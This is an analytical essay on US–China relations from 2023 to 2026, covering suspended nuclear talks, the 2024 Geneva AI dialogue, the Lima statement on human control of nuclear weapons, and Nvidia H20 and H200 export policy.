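If arms sales had been the main obstacle, China should have become readier to discuss limits on its nuclear forces after Trump put a large Taiwan arms package on hold in May 2026. Yet in October it was still refusing to enter any talks that could restrict its build-up, according to CNN's reporting in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. Arab News' *US meeting Russia, China teams in Geneva on nuclear issue* reports that the Chinese ambassador Shen Jian had rejected three-way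 talks with Washington and Moscow in February, citing the small size of China's arsenal. This evidence is imperfect, since Washington had approved a record sale only months before the hold and kept delivering fighters afterwards. Still, it favours the American explanation. Beijing's anger about Taiwan was probably sincere, but its dislike of nuclear transparency better explains why it was willing to give up these particular talks.

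Linking the talks to Taiwan was mostly tactical, because spare parts for Taiwan's F-16s don't alter the nuclear balance. A Chinese official could fairly reply that arming the island affects nuclear risk, since a war over Taiwan is the most likely cause of a nuclear conflict between the two countries. But that seems a better reason to hold the talks than to stop them.

### Quiet contacts and a new format

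The consultations had not resumed in their old form by late 2026. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) still dates the last US–China meeting on nuclear arms control to November 2023.

Officials still met less formally. An American delegation was due to meet its Chinese counterparts in Geneva in late February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva* (2026). Interfax's *WSJ узнала о тайных консультациях США и КНР*, a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the two sides talked around larger meetings in New York and Casablanca. The Americans used these contacts to press their allegation that China had secretly tested nuclear weapons, which Beijing denies.

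It is hard to tell how far the conversations went. One of CNN's sources said the Chinese first suggested reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Senior Chinese officials told the magazine that published the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) that they had not proposed any such visits. Quiet talks let both sides explore an idea and disown it later, but they also make it hard to tell when the talks have stalled.

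On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced in Shenzhen that their three countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They set out no steps towards limiting their arsenals, but Xi's published remarks omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins any arms control. If this dialogue meets, China will have returned to nuclear talks while still objecting to US arms sales to Taiwan, much as the Soviet Union returned in 1985 to talks with a new name and a wider subject.

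### Why Beijing left AI alone in 2024

Lin announced the suspension two months after Chinese and American officials met in Geneva to discuss AI, but he did not mention AI. At the same press conference, a Bloomberg reporter asked about American pressure on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their chip trade with China. Lin condemned Washington's "malicious attempts" to hold back the Chinese chip industry but announced no suspension in response to them.

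Lin gave no reason for leaving AI out. The most likely reason is that no second meeting of the AI talks had been scheduled, so there was nothing to call off. American officials had also not accused China of avoiding one, whereas that accusation had forced Lin to explain China's position on arms control.

Beijing may also have wanted to match its protest to its grievance by answering arms sales with a halt to arms talks. It probably also had more to gain from AI talks than from nuclear ones. In nuclear talks, China is the smaller power and is expected to disclose details of its arsenal, whereas AI talks with Washington confirm its standing as one of the two leading AI powers. These motives are plausible but inferred. The absence of the AI talks from Lin's statement is weak evidence that Beijing was protecting them, since it could let them lapse without an announcement.

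### The record package of December 2025

In December 2025 Trump approved $11 billion in arms for Taiwan, the largest sale ever, according to CNA's *Taiwan sees continued US arms sale support after midterm election*. It was worth more than ten times the four packages of 2023 and 2024 combined. On 26 December Beijing announced sanctions on 20 American defence companies and ten executives, freezing any assets they had in China and forbidding Chinese organisations to deal with them. A few days later China held large military exercises around Taiwan, but it did not announce a suspension of talks.

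The sanctions did little harm to Beijing, and probably little to the companies, because American arms makers cannot sell weapons to China anyway. Diplomacy continued, with the February contact in Geneva about two months after the sale and Trump's trip to Beijing in May. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* had warned early in the year that a dispute over a further Taiwan package might derail that trip.

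Beijing showed this restraint partly because it had already suspended the arms-control consultations. But it also left in place the military exchanges that had restarted in 2024, which it could have cut. The trade truce was then two months old, and Xi could raise Taiwan with Trump in person during an upcoming presidential visit.

Xi got further by discussing arms sales to Taiwan with Trump than China had by suspending talks. Davenport (2026), in *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*, recounts that the two leaders discussed the sales even though Ronald Reagan had assured Taiwan in 1982 that Washington would not consult Beijing about them. Trump then said that he was holding the next package, worth about $14 billion and mainly air and missile defences, "in abeyance", and called it "a very good negotiating chip". He had still not approved it in the week of the Shenzhen summit, according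 to NDTV's *Taiwan 'Urgently Needs' $14 Billion US Arms, Says Deal 'Up To' Trump*. Trump's taste for bargaining probably explains more of this than any Chinese tactic, but while he holds the package back, Beijing has a strong reason not to walk out of any talks.

China's reaction to a smaller irritation that autumn was correspondingly mild. Taiwan had received two new F-16V fighters and expected 64 more within the year. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. arms sales to China's Taiwan region* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman responded by restating China's opposition and asking Washington to act "prudently", but he named no penalty.

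### Which American acts lead to a suspension

Beijing cited Taiwan when it suspended talks in 2010, 2022 and 2024. It announced no suspension over US chip controls. Washington imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools on 7 October 2022, and five weeks later Biden and Xi restarted the climate talks in Bali. Washington tightened those controls on 17 October 2023, less than three weeks before Sun arrived for the arms-control round. Beijing has tended to answer trade restrictions with its own. In 2023, for example, it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use.

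A dispute over Taiwan is not enough by itself to make Beijing suspend talks. What else Beijing stands to lose at the time and which side wants the talks more are better predictors than the size of an arms sale. In 2022, Beijing cut off several kinds of help that Washington badly wanted, including work against the fentanyl trade. It suspended talks after about $1 billion of arms sales in 2024 but kept talking after $11 billion in 2025.

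Based on this record, a new chip rule probably would not lead Beijing to formally suspend the AI Dialogue, although Beijing might allow a meeting to be delayed. Approval of the $14 billion package would pose a greater risk to the dialogue, especially if it came when Beijing had no summit or truce to protect. However, the record may understate the risk from chip rules, because they are far more directly relevant to AI talks than to climate or nuclear talks.

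## The single AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They never held a second round, and neither government announced that the talks were over. The United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese technology shortly before the two sides agreed to talk and again in the week they met. The meeting is therefore the closest precedent for AI talks held alongside chip controls, though a single case provides little evidence.

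### A chip rule, then an agreement

On 17 October 2023 BIS rewrote the chip controls it had introduced a year earlier. The 2022 rule had covered only fast chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia had responded by legally selling China the A800 and H800, which did AI work about as fast as its best chips but had slower links. The new rule dropped the link-speed test and relied on TPP and performance density, which brought both chips under control. BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate.

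Beijing answered three days later by announcing that exporters of some kinds of graphite, a battery material, would need a licence. Xi still travelled to the United States. He met Biden on 15 November at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco, and they agreed that officials from both governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI, a sort of red phone. The new chip rule took effect two days after the summit.

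Rush Doshi, who led the negotiations for the Biden administration, said the administration's two priorities were to start recurring talks and to reach an understanding that neither government would connect AI to the command and control of nuclear weapons (Mint, *US and China pursue guardrails to stop AI rivalry from spiralling into*).

The first meeting took six months to arrange, and Washington announced two more restrictions in the last week. On 7 May 2024 the Commerce Department confirmed that it had withdrawn some licences to sell to Huawei, the Chinese phone and telecoms company. Intel and Qualcomm had used such licences to supply chips for Huawei's laptops and phones. On 14 May, the day of the Geneva meeting, Biden raised tariffs on a range of Chinese goods, quadrupling the duty on electric cars to 100 per cent and setting the duty on semiconductors to double to 50 per cent by 2025.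 Newspapers had reported the tariff plan several days earlier, so the Chinese delegation must have known about it.

Beijing accepted the talks a month after a major restriction and attended them in the same week as two smaller ones. This is decent evidence that technology restrictions alone do not keep it away. But Beijing had other reasons to go ahead both times. In November Xi wanted to repair the wider relationship after the balloon affair, and AI was a minor item on the agenda. In May the new tariffs fell heavily on electric cars, which China hardly sold in the United States, and Biden was running for re-election, so Beijing could attribute the tariffs to domestic politics. Attending also gave Beijing a chance to complain in person to Tarun Chhabra, who co-led the American delegation and whose White House office had helped to draw up the chip controls.

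On both occasions, talks were also just beginning. A government has more reason to attend when it doesn't yet know what the other side will offer than after a disappointing meeting. So the order of events in 2023 and 2024 is better evidence of whether AI talks can start under chip controls than of whether they can continue.

### Seven hours in a hotel

Roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, The Japan Times (2024) reported. Chhabra led the American side with Seth Center, then the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The other Americans came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

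Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) notes that the meeting produced no decisions or joint statement, as observers had expected. Each government published its own account instead. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) with the Chinese foreign ministry's version, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. The Chinese agenda comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

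| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the meeting | AI risk and safety | Technological risks of AI, global governance, and other issues of concern to either side |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| The rest of the world | Build a global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role in governing AI |
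| What should follow | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco |

Each government published its own complaint and left out the other's. The White House gave no examples of misuse. The Chinese ministry did not mention chips but described its stance on the American restrictions as stern, which is strong language for a meeting both governments called constructive.

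Before the meeting, Washington announced talks on risk and safety, while Beijing's announcement added "other issues of respective concern". That wording gave the Chinese delegation a way to raise export controls without breaking any agreement about the subject. Neither account included a date for another meeting.

### Different ideas of what the talks were for

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Center later gave a similar account in an NPR interview, carried in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026). He described the Chinese as professional and courteous but said they had "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, says more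 neutrally that the two sides had come expecting different conversations. The Americans wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese wanted the controls lifted.

The Chinese position was understandable from Beijing's perspective. An American official might propose that both governments identify capabilities that would make a model too dangerous to release. American companies are ahead, so they would reach any such threshold first, but they would also have done most of the work of defining it. Chinese companies would face a limit on something they had not yet built, while the same American government withheld the chips they needed to build it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

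One way to combine the two conversations was for the United States to relax its chip controls in return for Chinese promises of stricter safety measures. According to Singer, Washington rejected any such "chips for safety" deal in 2024, and he thinks it was right to. From the American point of view the trade was poor, because Washington could not check China's promises or get the chips back. But the refusal also meant that Beijing could not get what it most wanted from the talks.

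American participants disagree about whether the Chinese were sincere in playing down the risks. Sullivan thinks they were, because Chinese leaders cared much more about using AI across the economy than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, and so losing control of such a system seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and also went to Geneva, doubts that they were uninterested in AGI or unaware of its dangers. He points out that Chinese engineers follow American AI closely and complain that they are short of computing power.

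China's own record partly supports Remler. Two weeks before the Woodside summit, China had joined the United States and more than two dozen other governments in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". A vice-minister from the science ministry represented China at Bletchley, but the foreign ministry led in Geneva. Perhaps one part of the Chinese government took the danger seriously and another part conducted the talks, in which case Sullivan and Remler would both be partly right.

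The disagreement about the United Nations did less damage. Beijing prefers the UN because every member state has a vote there and many developing countries side with China, whereas Washington has more influence in smaller groups of rich democracies. Yet China had co-sponsored an American resolution on AI in the General Assembly in March 2024, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries develop the technology. Since they could support each other's resolutions, the two governments could probably have tolerated their different views about the UN's role.

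Most of this account comes from Americans, and negotiators whose talks achieved little have a reason to blame the other side. In the Chinese press, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) also cited experts who blamed American "hegemony" for undermining cooperation. The American account is still fairly credible on the main point, since the Chinese ministry itself reported that its delegation had complained about the restrictions.

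### Why nobody arranged a second round

It is hard to say when the talks stalled because the governments had set no date for a second meeting. The first came six months after they agreed to hold it. At the same pace, the second would have fallen in mid-November 2024, after the American election, but no meeting followed. By May 2026, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, the two governments had gone two years without formally discussing AI risks.

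Chip controls partly explain why there was no second meeting. They took up much of the first, and Washington's refusal to bargain over them gave Beijing little reason to ask for another. But the next big package of controls came in December 2024, after the six months had passed, so no new restriction broke off the talks. If chip controls kept Beijing from proposing a date that summer, they were the ones already in place when it agreed to talk.

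Doshi argues that China limited what the two sides could discuss by putting its foreign ministry in charge instead of a technical body such as the science ministry. Yang's department managed relations with the United States as a whole, and an official in that job will tend to treat AI as one more item in the relationship, to be raised together with chips and tariffs. This criticism is persuasive up to a point, but four of the six Chinese bodies in the room dealt with technology or economic planning, and their officials could have said more than they did. Beijing may have chosen the foreign ministry because it did not want a technical discussion, in which case that reluctance, more than the choice of ministry, limited the talks.

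Doshi and Singer both say that the Americans brought people who understood the technology to Geneva and the Chinese did not. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* says that expertise was "sorely lacking" there. It argues that the channel ended when the administration changed, mainly because it was staffed by diplomats and White House generalists, when it needed institutions that could test advanced models and had some authority over them.

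The official list of participants does not settle this. The Commerce Department housed both BIS and the new US AI Safety Institute, whose job was to test models, and the White House did not specify which of them sent someone. Chhabra and Center both held policy posts. The Asia Society's description seems more accurate about who led, but Doshi, who was defending his own administration's talks, may well be right about who else was there.

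Some of the officers who attended the Cold War naval meetings supported them, which suggests why staffing could matter. Nobody in Washington or Beijing depended on the AI talks for their daily work, so nobody had a strong reason to fight for a second round. But even technical staff might not have saved the talks, because an incoming president can tell a laboratory to stop talking to China as easily as he can tell a diplomat to.

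Trump's election best explains why the talks did not resume after January 2025. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned a week after Geneva that a Trump administration might suspend them. The new administration could let them lapse without doing so. Sullivan says he advised the incoming team to pick up the dialogue but found that it took a "far more laissez-faire" view of AI and was not very interested. Nobody in Washington was then pushing for the talks, and Beijing had never wanted them enough to do so itself.

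The election is a weaker explanation for the months before it. Beijing had a reason to wait and see who won, as Moscow may have done in 1984. But it reached an agreement on AI with Biden eleven days after his party lost, when waiting would have made the most sense.

The evidence suggests that the Geneva meeting left China with little to gain from a second, and that the United States, the only side pressing for one, then changed administrations. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) reports that scholars at the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing continued an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security through periods of high tension. Such talks are easier to sustain because the participants cannot commit their governments to anything, and because few people would notice if a government boycotted them.

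### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, for the last time as presidents. They "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to White House wording quoted by Reuters in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently. China's summary of the meeting included the same point about nuclear weapons. China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024).

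For most of 2024, Washington had been asking China to commit to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, as the United States, Britain and France had done in 2022. On the eve of the Geneva meeting, Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024) reported that American officials were urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, mentions in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control that year. In September, about 60 countries at a conference in Seoul endorsed a document calling for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but China declined to join them. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes a memorandum from the following month in which Biden ruled out using AI to get around the existing procedures for a nuclear launch.

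It is unclear why Beijing changed its mind between September and November. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked whether China's position had moved, and Sullivan did not explain the change. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he replied. "We had this agreement today."

The two occasions did differ in ways that would matter to Beijing. In Seoul, China would have been adding its name to a long text that American allies had organised, whereas in Lima it negotiated one sentence with Washington as an equal. China also gave up very little by agreeing to that sentence. It did not have to reveal anything about its nuclear forces, and the Communist Party has never shown any wish to let a machine, or anyone outside its leadership, decide on nuclear war.

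The wording covers only the decision to use the weapons. A military could still let AI watch for incoming missiles, judge whether an alarm is real and recommend a response, leaving a leader a few minutes to say yes or no. The leader might have no practical way to question the system's conclusions in that time, but would still be in control under the statement. Doshi's original aim, keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, was much broader. According to a summary of his views in AI Safety in China, the Chinese scholar Sun Chenghao considers such a total ban unrealistic and would rather have the two governments agree on more specific red lines.

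The Geneva talks deserve some of the credit for the statement. AI Safety in China calls it a product of the talks, which gave American officials a formal setting to raise the subject. How much they contributed is uncertain, because the leaders' advisers met separately that year and the working group may have done more of the drafting. The AI talks were available while China was refusing another round of arms-control talks. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that by June 2024 China had also not seriously answered three American proposals for reducing nuclear risk. Beijing could more easily accept a sentence about nuclear weapons when it was presented as an AI issue, because it was not being asked about the size of its arsenal.

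The presidents also argued about chips in Lima. Xi criticised the American policy of a "small yard, high fence", which means strict controls on a small number of technologies, and Biden defended it. Sullivan said that neither man's position was a surprise. The two leaders issued their first joint commitment on AI at the same meeting where they repeated their disagreement over export controls. This is better evidence that the two subjects can be kept apart than the fact that the Geneva meeting took place.

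Sullivan said the same day that he had no assurance that Trump would act on the statement. It lasted anyway, because it remains in force as long as neither government disowns it, while talks need officials, a date and someone willing to propose them. The Asia Society still described it in 2026 as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. When Kimmel asked veterans of official US–China talks to rate twelve possible subjects for an AI dialogue, nuclear risk was one of only two that they gave a better than even chance of progress. But the statement included no way to verify compliance, and outsiders cannot tell whether either military has changed anything because of it.

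### Memory chips and metals

On 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, BIS restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. It also controlled two dozen more types of chipmaking equipment and put 140 companies, most of them Chinese, on its list of firms that need a licence to buy American technology. These controls aimed more at China's ability to make its own processors than those of 2023, which had dealt mainly with the processors it could buy.

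China's commerce ministry responded the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use germanium in night-vision lenses as well as chips, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. The ministry also forbade companies in other countries to pass Chinese supplies on to American buyers. It could act this quickly because exporters of all three already needed its permission.

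The ban on the three metals was harsher than the graphite licences of October 2023, but Beijing again limited its response to trade and did not withdraw from the Lima statement. No AI talks were scheduled, so it is impossible to say whether Beijing would have cancelled a round. It paused the ban in November 2025, after the trade truce.

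## Nvidia's H20 and H200 sales to China in 2025 and 2026

In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had asked the Biden administration to lift its chip controls, and Washington had refused. The Trump administration relaxed some of them, letting Nvidia sell China the H20 in July 2025 and the much stronger H200 that December. No AI talks followed the H20 decision, which is evidence against the idea that chip sales lead to dialogue. The two governments agreed on the AI Dialogue nine months after the H200 decision, but by then Beijing had kept most of those chips out. The trade truce they made in Busan in October 2025 explains the agreement better than the H200 decision does.

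### A ban, a reversal and a share of the revenue

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to send H20s to China. The H20 still fell below the TPP threshold, so officials used a different measure. Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed in exchanging data with other chips, because officials feared such chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It had to forgo another $2.5 billion in sales and wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and purchase commitments, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*.

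The ban came during a tariff war. Trump had just raised duties on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. On 4 April China had begun requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals needed for the strong magnets in car motors and missiles. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply, and American carmakers ran short of magnets within weeks. In May the two governments agreed to a tariff pause, and in June they agreed to ease some export restrictions.

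In mid-July the administration said it would license the H20. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the reversal to the deal on magnets, and Bessent said Washington had used the ban as leverage in the spring trade talks. By their account, Washington allowed the first chip sale in exchange for metals, and neither man presented it as a step towards talks on AI.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, some former officials objected that the administration was trading national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, which earlier administrations had refused to do when China asked.

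John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House of Representatives' committee on China, objected to selling China the H20. He argued that officials should compare it with the best chip China could make in large numbers, not with the best American one, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. By that standard, the H20 would help China a great deal, since he expected Huawei's manufacturer to make only about 200,000 of Huawei's main AI processor that year. He proposed a moving export limit that would stay just ahead of Chinese production.

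In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said at the end of the month that the government had not yet published a regulation requiring the payment, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates, But China Tensions Cloud Its A.I. Chip* (2025).

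### Beijing tells companies not to buy

Lutnick explained the sales on television on 15 July. He said the United States would sell China only its "fourth best" chips, enough to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, which draws on the Financial Times, says senior Chinese leaders found his remarks insulting. "Addicted" was a poor choice of word because Britain had fought two wars in the nineteenth century to keep selling opium in China.

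On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. It cited proposals in Congress to make exported chips report their location, and suggested that someone might be able to track the H20 or switch it off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such a back door, and the regulator published no proof of one. The regulator and two economic ministries then looked for ways to steer companies away from the chip. China was also telling its data centres to buy at least half of their AI chips from domestic makers.

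Beijing's campaign against the H20 worked. Nvidia had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of the chips, but finished parts sat unused at an American packaging company after Beijing told firms to stop buying, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*. In late August 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, hoped for $2 billion to $5 billion of H20 revenue that quarter if restrictions eased, but the total was about $50 million.

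Lutnick's remark may have affected the timing of Beijing's actions, but the April ban had given Beijing a better reason to act. The ban showed that Washington could suddenly cut off the supply of chips, even those Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules, and its quick reversal in July would not have reassured anyone planning a data centre.

### Rare earths and the truce at Busan

The two governments put pressure on each other's companies that September. BIS added more Chinese firms to its Entity List of organisations that need a licence to buy American technology. Two days into trade talks in Madrid, China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken Chinese antitrust law.

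On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms. Until then the restrictions had applied only to companies named on the list, so a listed firm could often buy through a subsidiary. The new rule covered thousands of businesses that BIS had not named, and left exporters to work out who owned their customers.

China replied on 9 October by adding five rare-earth metals to the seven it already controlled. It also said that from December foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export many products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the products' value. Officials would decide case by case on rare earths for making advanced chips, or for AI research with possible military uses. China had copied the American method of controlling goods made abroad, and could now in principle delay production at the factories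 in Taiwan and South Korea that make the chips Washington was restricting.

The next day, Trump threatened to add a 100 per cent tariff and restrict exports of critical software from 1 November. He also said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi at the end of the month as planned. They met anyway, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

The truce they agreed there paused the newest measures. Washington suspended its ownership rule for a year, halved a 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and dropped its threat of a 100 per cent tariff. Beijing suspended its October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans. But China kept the rare-earth licences it had introduced in April, and the United States kept its controls on advanced chips, so each could still do the other serious economic harm.

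According to the White House's summary of the deal, China would end its investigations of American chip companies and let a factory owned by Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips, resume exports. The summary included no American commitments on semiconductors, including AI chips, and no plan for AI talks. In the Chinese account, Xi listed AI among promising areas for cooperation, which also included telephone fraud and infectious diseases.

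Tom's Hardware's *Echoing Trump's sentiments, America's finance chief Bessent says the most advanced AI* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips apparently did not come up at Busan, even in private. A few days later, Bessent said China might be able to buy Blackwells once Nvidia had several better products, perhaps in one or two years. He was describing a policy of selling China chips once they were outdated, regardless of how Beijing behaved.

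### The H200 offer and its conditions

On 8 December 2025, less than six weeks after meeting Xi in Busan, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 per cent. He wrote that he had told Xi, who had "responded positively". Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu was more guarded, saying he hoped Washington would "take concrete actions" to keep supply chains stable, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China sparks US security* (2025).

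BIS codified the decision in a January 2026 rule. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that case-by-case review applied only to exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they would have to pass through the United States before going to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that the government planned to inspect them there and collect its 25 per cent as an import duty. Taxing the chips as imports avoided, at least in form, the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

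Besides capping shipments and requiring laboratory tests, the Bureau of Industry and Security set conditions on who could use the chips. Chinese buyers had to screen their customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips over the internet. Exporters had to list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The rule also covered only chips already on sale in the United States, so Nvidia could not design a new one to fit just under the limits. None of the conditions concerned the safety of the models that buyers would train, although the rule was an obvious place to include one.

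Some Chinese companies apparently had a say in these conditions. Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, told congressional investigators that Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, sent him a draft around the start of 2026. Teter passed it to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, combined their edits into a common position, and presented it on a call with several US agencies. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), a hostile summary by the committee's Republican majority, so Teter may have put it differently. If it is broadly right, Chinese companies and American officials were negotiating about AI hardware through Nvidia while their governments had no formal talks on AI risk.

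The sales met opposition in Congress. On 21 January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 to advance a bill tightening control of chip exports, although David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, objected to it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The vote did not change the law, but it gave Beijing another reason to doubt that the offer would last.

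Beijing did not accept the offer quickly. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Chinese officials held emergency meetings in December and considered making companies buy a set proportion of domestic chips with every H200. The government was also weighing up to $70 billion in support for its chip industry, according to Eastland's *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (2025). In January, customs officers reportedly told freight agents that H200s could not enter the country. Nvidia had hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 by the Lunar New Year in mid-February.

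### How many H200s reached China

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the sellers had requested. These figures come from records that the House committee published in November, which WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) summarises. BIS approved a smaller share for Alibaba, 75,000 chips out of roughly 950,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

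Approval permits a sale but does not mean the chips have shipped. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the records marked the large orders as "not shipped". Kessler told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Sales then picked up. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the three months to 25 October, about 2 per cent of its revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that this figure covers all Hopper chips, including the H20 as well as the H200. Nvidia did not publish the price or the number sold, but if nearly all of the revenue came from H200s at $25,000 to $40,000 each, it sold roughly 60,000 to 96,000 of them.

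Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Another source said several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $25,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth $15 billion, several times what Nvidia reported selling to China under licence. Nvidia might not yet have counted them as sales, some might have arrived outside the licensing programme, or the two sources might be wrong. The figure of 10,000 per company fits the accounts much better, so probably tens of thousands of licensed H200s had entered mainland China by November. Smugglers brought in an unknown number more.

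On 17 November Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Three days later Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese customers who wanted to build their own chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Scott Bessent Says Trump-Xi Talks Did Not Address Jensen Huang*.

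Chinese companies did want the H200, and Bessent's phrase is misleading if it suggests otherwise. Alibaba alone had sought almost a million H200s. An unofficial seller in mainland China was offering a server with eight of them for about $900,000, three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia chip that met the export rules. The Chinese government was keeping orders down. In the summer it had reportedly told firms that they could buy a limited number of H200s, fewer than 200,000 in all, to train models, but should use Chinese chips to run the models.

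### Dependence, goodwill and leverage

The Americans who favoured selling mostly argued that it would keep China dependent on American technology. Sacks said that the United States would have lost if Huawei's AI chips were everywhere in five years, and that selling China older Nvidia chips would take customers from Huawei. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that China had about half of the world's AI researchers, and that the company whose technology they used would be well placed to lead everywhere else. He also thought that the export controls had already failed, because they assumed that China could not make AI chips.

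The argument that dependence would encourage dialogue assumes that a China running its AI on American chips would have more to lose from a quarrel, and so would be more willing to talk and less likely to walk out. Trump's remark about Xi's positive response suggests that he also hoped the sales would create goodwill. Both ideas have some basis, since countries that trade heavily have reasons to keep meeting, and the Chinese delegation in Geneva had cared more about chips than about anything else on the agenda.

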